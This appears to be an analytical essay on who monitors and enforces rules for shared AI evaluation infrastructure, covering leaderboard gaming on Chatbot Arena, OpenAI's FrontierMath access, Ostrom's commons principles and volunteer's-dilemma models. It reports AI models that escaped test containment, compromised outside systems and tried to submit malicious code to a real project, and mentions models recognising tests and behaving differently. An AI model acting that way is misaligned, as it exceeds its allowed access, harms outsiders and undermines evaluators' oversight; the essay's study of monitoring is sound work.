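# Who Monitors and Who Enforces When AI Developers Share Evaluation Infrastructure

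## What AI developers share when they share evaluation

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its developer keeps it under control. The companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, run many evaluations themselves. They also rely on test questions, rankings, testing software and outside experts that their competitors use. Shared evaluation infrastructure means everything of this kind that more than one developer relies on. It comes with rules, mostly informal. For instance, developers should not train models on the test questions, and they should give outside testers enough time to do their work. Someone has to check whether developers follow these rules, and someone has to act when they don't, but few existing arrangements assign either job.

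According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, evaluators typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure capability. If a model is very good at hacking or biology, the developer may add measures that make it decline certain requests from the general public. Other tests look for bad conduct, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for, and a poor result may lead the developer to fix and retest the model or postpone its release. Others examine the company's safety procedures rather than the model. Developers often publish results in a "system card", a report that accompanies a new model, sometimes with little detail about how the testers reached them. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research (a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI), told NPR that it is very difficult to get results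 that apply much beyond the settings tested. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave accordingly. A pass is therefore fairly weak evidence, even when everyone involved has acted honestly.

### Five things in common use

A held-out test set consists of questions that its makers keep secret so that no developer can train a model on them. Humanity's Last Exam, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in 2025, has 2,500 public questions at the edge of expert knowledge and a separate private set. A model that does much better on the public questions than on comparable private ones was probably trained on the public ones.

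A public leaderboard ranks models side by side. Berkeley researchers started one in 2023 under the name Chatbot Arena. Visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the site ranks the models based on these votes. Open testing software feeds tasks to a model, records what the model does and scores the outcome. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, wrote one such package, Inspect, and released it in 2024 for anyone to use.

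Developers also share evaluators. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit evaluator that works with several developers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August 2026 METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of a security incident at OpenAI. Five days later, OpenAI's rival Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was also planning an independent review with METR.

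For about two years, most leading developers voluntarily let the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing institute, probe their models before or shortly after release. In September 2026, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, a first for a major model according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

### Which parts run out

Economists sort goods by two properties: how costly it is to keep people from benefiting, and whether one person's use leaves less for the next. A public good is costly to fence off, and use does not diminish it; a weather forecast is the usual example. A club good, such as a subscribers' newsletter, also survives any amount of reading, but its owner can cheaply keep outsiders out. With a common-pool resource, such as a fishing ground, exclusion is costly and every catch leaves fewer fish. (A sandwich is a private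 good: easy to withhold, and gone once somebody eats it.)

In *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, the second chapter of *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom also distinguished a resource system from the units people take out of it. Many boats can use the same fishing ground, but only one can land any given fish. If somebody improves the ground, every boat benefits, including those whose owners did nothing.

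Evaluation infrastructure is a mixture, and the labels attach to its parts:

| Part | Can its keeper shut a developer out? | What use depletes | Closest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published test method, open testing software | No | Nothing except the maintainers' time | Public good |
| A leaderboard's ranking, as something to read | No | Nothing | Public good |
| Lessons that developers exchange in private | Yes | Nothing | Club good |
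| Working hours at an evaluator or a government institute | Yes | Hours | Private good, from a common pool of trained people |
| Secret test questions | Yes, but the ranking then has gaps | Secrecy | Common-pool resource |
| Credibility of a pass | Hardly | Readers' trust | Common-pool resource |

Some of these entries, such as the public goods, are debatable. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, follows Ostrom's later work with Charlotte Hess in arguing that a benchmark is a commons even though copying it takes nothing away. Somebody has to curate the questions, document them, host them and vouch for where they came from, and time spent on one of these tasks can't be spent on the others. That seems right about the upkeep, but the method, once published, remains as useful to the hundredth user as to the first.

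An hour of an evaluator's time is a private good by the textbook definition, because the evaluator can turn a developer away. But developers draw on the same limited supply of people who can do the work. NPR reported that Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, put the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide, and Dave Kasten of the evaluator Palisade Research said that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Two developers who release in the same fortnight may therefore compete for the same people, and neither has to pay for training more of them.

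Test questions become harder to keep secret the more they are used. Unless an evaluator runs the model on its own machines, every secret question passes through the developer's computers, and the developer could keep a copy. OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating an agreement to stress-test each other's commercial models, and according to Fladgate, each side would guarantee under the proposed terms not to retain the other's data. The keeper of a test set could protect its questions by refusing to test models from developers it distrusts, but readers want a ranking that includes every major model, so the keeper has good reason to test them all.

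Of the things developers share, the credibility of a passing result is most like Ostrom's fish, a common stock that any user can deplete. Any developer can announce that its model did well, and each unreliable announcement makes the next one less informative, whoever makes it. This has already happened with public benchmarks. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco recall in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 disclosed that several standard benchmarks had accidentally been included in the training data, and that the report on Meta's Llama 2 and later outside analyses identified similar contamination. Readers then had trouble telling which leaderboard gains reflected better models and which reflected familiarity with the questions, so developers who had kept their training data clean lost credibility too.

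### Monitoring, enforcement and two kinds of free-riding

Monitoring means finding out whether participants keep the rules, and enforcement means imposing a consequence on those who break them. For example, the maintainer of a test set is monitoring when it compares a model's scores on the public and private questions and finds a suspicious gap. It is enforcing the rules if it then removes the model from the ranking. Different parties can do the monitoring and the enforcement, and either can exist without the other. An outside researcher may find the gap but have no power over the ranking, while the site that runs the ranking may never check for one.

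Free-riding means benefiting from a shared good without contributing to it. A developer free-rides when it quotes its leaderboard score in every announcement but contributes no questions, money or staff time to the leaderboard. Second-order free-riding is subtler, because the free-rider follows all the rules but leaves others to enforce them. For example, engineers at a developer that never trains on test questions might notice that a rival's score looks too good, but say nothing because proving it would take weeks and invite a public dispute, while every other honest developer would benefit just as much from the result.

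Ostrom (1990) argued that designing and enforcing rules for a shared resource is itself a collective good, with the same temptation to leave the work to others. She also complained that people who recommend central control of a commons tend to treat monitoring and sanctioning as routine. She thought an arrangement's success depends on such details, including who does the monitoring and what keeps them doing it.

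### Ostrom's eight principles, and where the comparison fails

*Governing the Commons* compares fisheries, irrigation systems, pastures and forests whose users had governed themselves, some for centuries, with others where self-government had broken down. From the comparison Ostrom drew eight design principles that the lasting arrangements tended to have in common. In the form in which Garrido-Merchán restates them, they come to this:

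1. Everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it.
2. The rules on use suit local conditions and match what users take to what they contribute.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Those who monitor the resource and its users answer to the users, or are users themselves.
5. Penalties for breaking a rule rise with the seriousness and context of the offence.
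6. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly and cheaply, close to home.
7. Outside authorities do not contest the users' right to make their own rules.
8. In a larger system, smaller bodies carry out these tasks inside bigger ones, in several layers.

These eight regularities come from case studies, and an arrangement that follows all of them can still collapse. Garrido-Merchán proposes using them to classify AI institutions, including evaluation benchmarks. They work tolerably well as a checklist, but using them to predict that AI developers will govern themselves goes beyond the limits Ostrom set on the theory. In the same chapter, she confined the analysis to users who have no power in the market for the final product and whose actions do not much affect people outside the resource, and AI developers meet neither condition.

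Six companies signed the main American agreement on AI safety in 2026, whereas about a hundred fishers worked the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, one of Ostrom's examples. A small group should find it easier to monitor its members, but it would struggle to expel one, because a leaderboard without one of the leading developers is much less useful to readers. A handful of large firms that agree on common rules can also shut out newcomers. According to Fladgate, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that developers could coordinate on safety, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission warned that this could be "moat digging". The warning is a fairly reasonable challenge to the seventh principle.

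Rivalry shortens developers' time horizons. Ostrom observed that local fishers who hope their children will fish the same waters value next year's stock highly, while owners of trawlers that can move along the coast value it less. Developers can't move on as trawlers can, but they may value a lead of a few months over a competitor more than the state of a benchmark next year. A benchmark also can't replenish itself as a fish stock can, because a leaked question never becomes secret again and somebody has to write a new one. Gasser and colleagues argue that every metric decays under enough pressure to score well on it, and that models can adapt to test conditions without any human telling them to. If they are right, restraint by developers can make a benchmark last longer but not indefinitely, so the case for restraint is weaker than it is for a fishery.

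The harm to outsiders matters most. Overfishing mainly hurts the people who fish, but when a dangerous model passes a poor test, much of the damage may fall on people who had no say in the test and may not know it exists. Under the fourth principle, monitors answer to the users of the resource, here the developers. Such monitors have good reason to catch a developer that cheats its rivals, but much less reason to look for a danger that all the developers would prefer to overlook.

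### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' cyberattack skills with the usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them, reached the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for much of the field. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. On July 30 it reported that three of its models had compromised real systems at three organisations during tests with an outside partner, Irregular. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Days later the UK AI Security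 Institute reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a test where the institute had deliberately allowed internet access.

In all of these cases the harm arose from evaluation itself, and in the Irregular case it arose at the boundary between a developer and its evaluator. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a common set of practices.

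By the end of September, Google and Meta had also confirmed containment failures, and Australia's prime minister had revealed that an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) had got into a government health statistics portal in June. OpenAI acknowledged several incidents only after third parties had reported them, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. Mint's *‘Jailbreak-like...’: AI's ‘unexpected’ behaviour mounts concerns* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found signs that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face as early as May 13. OpenAI replied that its incident report had already covered that day's event, but researchers who reviewed the activity thought it went further than the report described. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*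 (2026) reports that the company disclosed four more incidents in October, including two that it rated "critical" and had taken months to discover or disclose.

Developers responded by promising outside scrutiny. In mid-September Amodei called for slower development and for third-party evaluators with permanent access to check safety measures, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed the call. Anthropic also announced a partnership with evaluators who would work inside the company. On September 29 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX), signed an accord with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and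 an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems found. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of companies that "self-police", while the text left open the possibility of turning the steps into law later. In December the six companies agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The auditors will report to a board committee at the company they audit.

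## Mapping who can see a breach and who gains from its detection

The external auditors that the six companies have promised to hire may well catch some breaches, but an auditor who works with one developer is unlikely to notice that a leaderboard favours another. Because different people hold the evidence of different breaches, the first step in assigning monitors is to list, for each breach, who can observe it, who benefits if somebody detects it, who bears the burden of looking for it, and who would rather not know.

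The mapping only works if each breach is a specific act, and "gaming the benchmarks" is too broad. Training on test questions shows up in the scores, where the keeper of the test can find it, but a developer that enters twenty versions of a model and publishes the best score leaves a trace mainly in the leaderboard's records. The last column should also include parties that have done nothing wrong. For example, the keeper of a test set may dread finding a leak because it would then have to replace the questions.

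| Breach | Who can observe it | Who benefits from detection | Who bears the cost of looking | Who would rather not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer trains on test questions | Its own training staff; the keeper of the test, indirectly, by comparing scores on public and held-out questions | Rivals with clean training data; readers of the ranking | The keeper, who must write and run fresh questions | The developer; a keeper whose test would lose its value |
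| A developer tests many private versions and publishes the best | The developer; the leaderboard's operator | Rivals who entered one version; readers | The operator, at little cost, from its own records; an outsider, at great cost | The developer; an operator that wants leading developers to keep entering models |
| A developer submits a weaker model than the one in use, or one tuned for the test | The developer; the tester, if it can compare the two models | People who rely on the model in use; rivals | The tester, who must test twice | The developer |
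| Someone leaks test items | The person who leaks them and whoever receives them; the keeper sees odd scores later | Other developers; the people who wrote the questions | The keeper | The recipient; a keeper who must replace the questions |
| A sponsor has undisclosed access to a test | The sponsor and the keeper | Rivals; question writers; readers | Hardly anyone, because the keeper already knows | The sponsor and the keeper would rather others did not |
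| An evaluator softens its findings | Its own staff; the developer, if it sees a draft | The public; customers; stricter evaluators | Whoever repeats the tests | The evaluator and the developer |
| A test harms an outsider | The organisation running the test; the outsider, who may not know the cause | The outsider, and anyone the next test might reach | The organisation running the test, which must read its logs | That organisation; the developer of the model |

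Comparing the table's second and third columns shows whether those who can observe a breach also gain from its detection. If they do, and checking takes little effort, it may be enough to leave them free to publish. If they gain nothing, or lose, the arrangement needs an assigned monitor with access to whatever they can see. In all seven rows, the people best able to see the breach took part in it or allowed it, so every row needs a monitor of some kind. Rivals and readers usually gain from detection, but they see little.

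The cost column helps define the monitor's job. When a leaderboard's operator already holds the records, monitoring mostly requires a duty to disclose them. But someone who suspects an evaluator of softening its findings has to pay to repeat the tests to get new evidence. The people who benefit from detection would be the natural ones to fund this, but they are scattered, and an evaluator that depends on the developer for its next contract is unlikely to volunteer.

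In the third row, the developer's motive depends on the kind of test. A weaker model is more likely to pass a test for dangerous abilities, so a developer that wants to release quickly might submit one. On a popularity ranking, the developer would do better with a version tuned to please voters.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The operator of Chatbot Arena knows how many private versions each developer enters because it runs the site, but outsiders had to infer the number. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) combined several sources that together covered 243 models, 42 developers and two million "battles", the site's term for head-to-head comparisons. The site publishes results only for models that the public can use. To find the others, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and worked out which developers' models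 had taken part, including anonymous ones.

The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and one from the startup Reka. Academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images, for a total of 43. These are minimum figures because the researchers watched for only three months.

Entering many versions helps because an Arena score is an estimate. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that infers each model's strength from which models beat which others. The method is reliable only if the results fed into it are an unbiased sample. Suppose a developer enters N versions of about equal strength, with measured scores s₁ to s_N, and publishes only the highest. Then

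E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s_k]

for any single version k, provided that N is at least two and the scores vary at all. (E stands for the average over many repetitions.) The size of the gain depends on how much the scores vary. If they follow a bell curve, the best of 10 lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 about 2.2.

The two sides disagree about how large that variation is. Singh and colleagues simulated the practice and report a gain of roughly 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and roughly 50 points from 20 in another, which is hard to reconcile. LMArena, the operator now called Arena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the variation in their simulation arbitrarily. Its own analysis put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes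 came in. On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its battles against the lower-ranked model, and one with an 11-point lead about 52%.

LMArena's figure is plausible if the versions are equally good and differ only by luck in the voting. But visitors may also like some versions more than others, and new votes don't erase the gain from picking a version they prefer. LMArena answers that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that a developer who chooses this way is fitting its model to Arena's visitors, which is different from making a better model, and that a rival who enters only one version can't do this. Their argument seems stronger. Even the gain from luck could matter at launch, when developers announce their rankings, because LMArena used to list a model once it had 2,000 votes, including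 votes from before its release.

The researchers also tried the practice on the live site. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap. They also overlap for the other pair, so neither experiment measures the gain precisely. But a developer that can enter twice and keep the better score benefits from this kind of error.

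Private versions also give developers data, since a developer that hosts its own model receives the prompts visitors send to it. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7%. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that this result may not carry over to human voters, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by another model.

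Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the developers that had tested most heavily. In the autumn of 2024 they noticed that visitors seemed to see Cohere's model less often than its proprietary rivals. When they asked the organisers why, they learned about the private testing. So a party that stood to gain from detection did the monitoring, and it took some effort to reconstruct what the operator could have looked up.

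A rival's accusation deserves checking, and LMArena disputed several points. It said that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard rather than 8.8%. But the paper's estimates for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, so the disagreement is mostly over which models to call open. LMArena also denied favouritism. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many versions as capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself had tested nine pre-release models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues suspect that only some developers knew about the option. Both accounts could be right if the option was open to everyone but mainly large developers used it.

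The operator has since changed some of its rules. In its *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025, LMArena provided for marking a score as preliminary until the model has enough votes cast after its release, and promised a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that the site had quietly dropped 205 models, while its official list had 47. Under the rules that Arena published on April 30, 2026, public models usually have equal chances of appearing in a battle, whereas the earlier policy favoured high scorers. Neither version limits the number of private entries or requires developers to publish every score, which were the researchers' first two recommendations. Arena still sends the results of anonymous tests only to the developer, so readers can't tell how many attempts preceded a published score.

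In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 entry on the same leaderboard turned out to differ from the version Meta had released for download. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the operator described the entry as a "customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. The operator published more than 2,000 of the entry's battles and added the downloadable version to the site. Arena's 2026 rules require a developer that launches a model early on Arena to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two differ.

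That rule is reasonably easy to monitor, because anyone can test the public version once it exists. Monitoring is harder for a government institute that checks a model for dangerous abilities before release. It can't make the comparison until the final version appears, and if the developer keeps its strongest model for internal use, the comparison may never be possible.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

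FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research group, announced in November 2024. To prevent leaks, the mathematicians who wrote the problems signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them up in certain online editors. Many of them didn't know that OpenAI was paying for the work and could see most of the questions and answers.

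On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had scored about 25% on the benchmark. The same day, Epoch released a new version of its paper that included thanks to OpenAI for its support, which the four earlier versions had not mentioned. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to the change and repeated second-hand reports that OpenAI had the answers as well as the questions. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the group had made a mistake. He wrote that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access, and that it should have negotiated harder.

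Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then gave a slightly different account of the contract. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November launch and received only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did not prevent Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor.

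The two parties that knew about the access both had reasons to keep quiet, and the people who would have gained from knowing had no way to find out. Epoch could easily have told the mathematicians. An assigned monitor would have needed only a copy of the contract to discover the access.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI used the problems improperly. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. In the comments on the post, one of the mathematicians asked how anyone would check that, and added that people often don't notice when they are training on such data. Other readers pointed out that OpenAI could test successive versions of a model on the problems and keep whatever improved the score. That would help OpenAI without breaking its promise not to train on them, and only its staff would see it.

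As a remedy, Epoch planned to give OpenAI the questions but not the solutions for a set of 50 problems. Epoch could then compare a model's scores on these 50 with its scores on the rest, without any access to OpenAI's training data. The set was not ready when the dispute broke out. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed that OpenAI had reported its o3 score accurately but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on held-out problems.

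The held-out part later grew. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states that OpenAI could see all 290 problems in the benchmark's three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. In the hardest tier, Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, and Epoch kept the other 20 entirely to itself. Together with Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, it gives three comparisons:

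| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, where Epoch holds them out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, the middle column should be higher. It is higher in only one of the three comparisons, and Epoch found that neither of the GPT-5.4 Pro differences was statistically significant. This is decent evidence against heavy cheating but much weaker evidence against mild cheating, because Tiers 1–3 have only 53 problems with held-out solutions, so a gap of up to about 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

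The restricted access also did harm that took longer to emerge. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores then rose for all models while their ranking stayed similar, so the errors had been lowering every developer's results. Every developer had an interest in finding them, but only OpenAI could compare its model's answers with any of the unpublished solutions.

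OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, and Epoch now says so on the benchmark's page. This access has evidently not guaranteed OpenAI first place, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the revised benchmark in June with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

### A government test that reached outsiders

Cohere and the FrontierMath mathematicians had chosen to take part in an evaluation and could complain to the people who ran it. The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test reached people who had not chosen to take part. To compare two simulated computer networks, the institute had seven models make a total of 122 attempts at a cybersecurity task on them. It allowed internet access, and it switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do.

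AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project, but the project's maintainer, who reviews proposed changes, rejected it. The institute found no evidence that the actions caused harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because somebody was alert.

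The maintainer could see that the code was bad but presumably could not tell that a government safety test had produced it. The institute kept a full record of every run but had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it happened. The actions began on July 25, and the institute noticed them only on July 28, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine. It stopped all the runs within an hour. Anthropic and OpenAI had built the models, but neither was running the test.

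The institute also had reasons not to look too closely, since it had set up the conditions itself. It concedes that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so the task seemed impossible to solve by the intended route. An evaluator that finds such problems in its own logs damages its own reputation. The institute nevertheless notified GitHub, the platform that hosts the project, contacted others who were affected, and published its account on August 4, a week after the alert. A public body may be more willing to report against its own interest than a company with customers to lose, but the maintainer had no say in whether the institute did so.

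Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by calling for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. The institute warned against reading too much into a few events under unusual conditions, and it could not yet say to what extent the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. That uncertainty matters for judging the model, but less for deciding who should watch the next test, because the maintainer received real code either way.

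Searching old tests for similar cases is expensive. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute had scanned around 40,000 past transcripts, containing close to four million messages. After the separate incidents in tests built by its outside partner, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew of and no others as serious. A government institute or a large developer can afford searches on this scale, but an open-source maintainer can't and has no access to the transcripts.

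The institute has promised monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, tighter controls on internet access, and extra checks that each task can be solved as intended. These measures should help it see what happens during its tests. It also plans an independent review by METR, whose staff did not design the test and have less to lose from an unflattering answer, though the two organisations were still settling the scope when the institute published. None of this gives a stranger who receives suspicious code a way to ask whether it came from a safety test. A monitor for this kind of breach would have to accept reports from people who have never heard of the evaluator and check them against the evaluator's logs.

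## Working out whether anyone will monitor without being assigned to

Cohere's researchers investigated Chatbot Arena without being asked, and their findings also helped every other developer that had entered only one version. So some monitoring happens without being assigned. Game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to work out how much monitoring to expect.

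Whether anyone will monitor without being assigned to depends on the kind of checking. Searching millions of old test transcripts takes a lot of work, and each additional hour may turn up something new. Checking whether a developer released the same model it entered on a leaderboard takes one competent tester, and a second adds little.

### When every hour of checking helps

Suppose six developers rely on the same leaderboard. Any of them can spend money looking for contaminated scores, and each unit spent makes the ranking more trustworthy, which is worth 0.3 units to each developer. The group gains 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 from a unit that costs 1, so the monitoring is worth doing. But the developer that pays gets back only 0.3, a net loss of 0.7.

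If a developer has a budget y and spends g on monitoring, and all six together spend G, its payoff is

y − g + 0.3G.

Spending one more unit on monitoring changes a developer's own payoff by −1 + 0.3 = −0.7, whatever the other five do. With a budget of 1 each, each developer ends up with 1.8 if all six spend it on monitoring and with 1 if nobody does. A developer that keeps its money while the other five pay gets 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5, which is why it is hard to keep all six paying.

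The figure of 0.3 is an illustration, but the conflict arises for any value between one sixth and 1. Below one sixth, monitoring costs the group more than it brings in. Above 1, a developer would monitor for its own benefit, and the others would benefit for free. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Cohere may have been in roughly that member's position, since it had its own model on the ranking.

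An agreement could help. If four of the six developers commit to paying, each of the four gets 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, more than the 1 each would have if nobody paid, although the two outsiders get 2.2. Three members would get only 0.9 each, so they wouldn't pay. A pact of exactly four can therefore hold together, because each member knows that leaving would end it. A pact of five is less stable, since one member could leave and let the other four carry on. A rule that the pact takes effect only if all six join isn't very believable, because if one refused, the other five would still be better off going ahead. Someone would also have to check that the members spend what they promised.

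### When one check is enough

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a game in which a single volunteer can provide a benefit for everyone. Suppose each of n developers can check for a breach. If at least one checks, the breach is exposed and all n gain b, but each one that checks loses c, which is less than b. If nobody checks, nobody gains anything. Each developer would rather check than leave the breach undiscovered, but would most like another developer to check.

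If nothing marks out one developer as the obvious volunteer, each may check with some probability p. The chance that none of the other n − 1 developers checks is then (1 − p)^(n−1), and a developer compares two payoffs:

- checking: b − c
- not checking: b × [1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)]

In equilibrium, where no developer can do better by changing its own plan, these must be equal, because a developer that strictly preferred one option would always choose it. Setting them equal gives (1 − p)^(n−1) = c/b, and therefore

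p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

The chance that all n developers leave the job to someone else is (1 − p)^n, or

(c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If checking costs a quarter of what exposure is worth to each developer, the formulas give these results:

| Developers | Chance that a given developer checks | Chance that nobody checks | Chance that two or more check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% | 56% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% | 46% |
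| 6 | 24% | 19% | 45% |
| 20 | 7% | 23% | 42% |

The last column shows wasted effort, at least when one check is enough. On average each developer gets b − c, the same as if it always checked, so it gains nothing from having five other potential monitors. The game also has equilibria in which one developer always checks and the others never do. These leave no gaps and waste no effort, but the developers need some way to decide who will check. Diekmann concluded that the game has a definite rational answer only when the players can communicate freely.

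The volunteer's dilemma model predicts that as a group grows, each person volunteers less often and the chance that nobody volunteers rises. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) confirmed the first prediction but found the opposite of the second, since larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer. Adding random variation to people's choices in the model can explain this result.

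Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, had 252 students in Zurich play a game about theft. One player could take 50 units from each of the others, and any victim could pay 25 to make the thief return everybody's money. Each victim paid 47% of the time when there were two victims and 24% of the time when there were five, compared with theoretical predictions of 50% and 16%. Groups with five victims still recovered the money about as often as groups with two. If victims decide independently, these rates give a 75% chance that at least one of five pays and a 72% chance that at least one of two does.

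The rise from 6% to 18% therefore poorly predicts what happens when more developers enter the market. But the experiments support the claim that each participant becomes more willing to wait for someone else.

### Unequal costs and rivalry

Real developers differ in size, skill and what they can see. *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann, 1993) gives the example of a price cartel in which one firm undercuts the others and any member can punish it, some more cheaply than others. If all the members choose at random whether to punish, as in the calculation above, the firm that can punish most cheaply is the least likely to do it. A firm with low costs hesitates only if it is fairly sure that the others will act, so the others must act more often for the equilibrium to hold.

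People don't behave as the formula predicts. Diekmann gave the game to 328 students in Mannheim and analysed the answers of the 301 who understood it. In one two-player version, the benefit was 100 points, and one player would lose 20 points by volunteering while the other would lose 80. The formula predicts that 80% of the players who would lose 20 points, and 20% of those who would lose 80, would leave the job to the other player. In fact, 16% and 93% did. Most players evidently expected the person who would lose less to volunteer. In groups of five, where the players' losses differed much less, Diekmann found no clear pattern.

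Przepiorka and Diekmann later got a clearer result in larger groups. When one victim could recover the money for 25 units and the others had to pay 35, that victim paid 88% of the time in groups of two victims and 73% in groups of five. In the last five of the 15 rounds analysed, these rates rose to 90% and 84%. The other victims almost never paid. So even a modest difference in cost can settle who acts, as long as everyone can see the difference and has had some practice.

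This is fairly encouraging for shared evaluation, because the effort of checking differs enormously between observers, as it did between Arena and Cohere's researchers. But the volunteer's dilemma assumes that everyone gains enough from exposure to justify checking, and the observers who can check most easily often don't. Arena and Epoch AI both had reasons to keep quiet. For such an observer, the benefit of exposure, b, may be zero or negative, and easy access won't lead it to check. Then either a rival does the checking with much more effort, or nobody does it.

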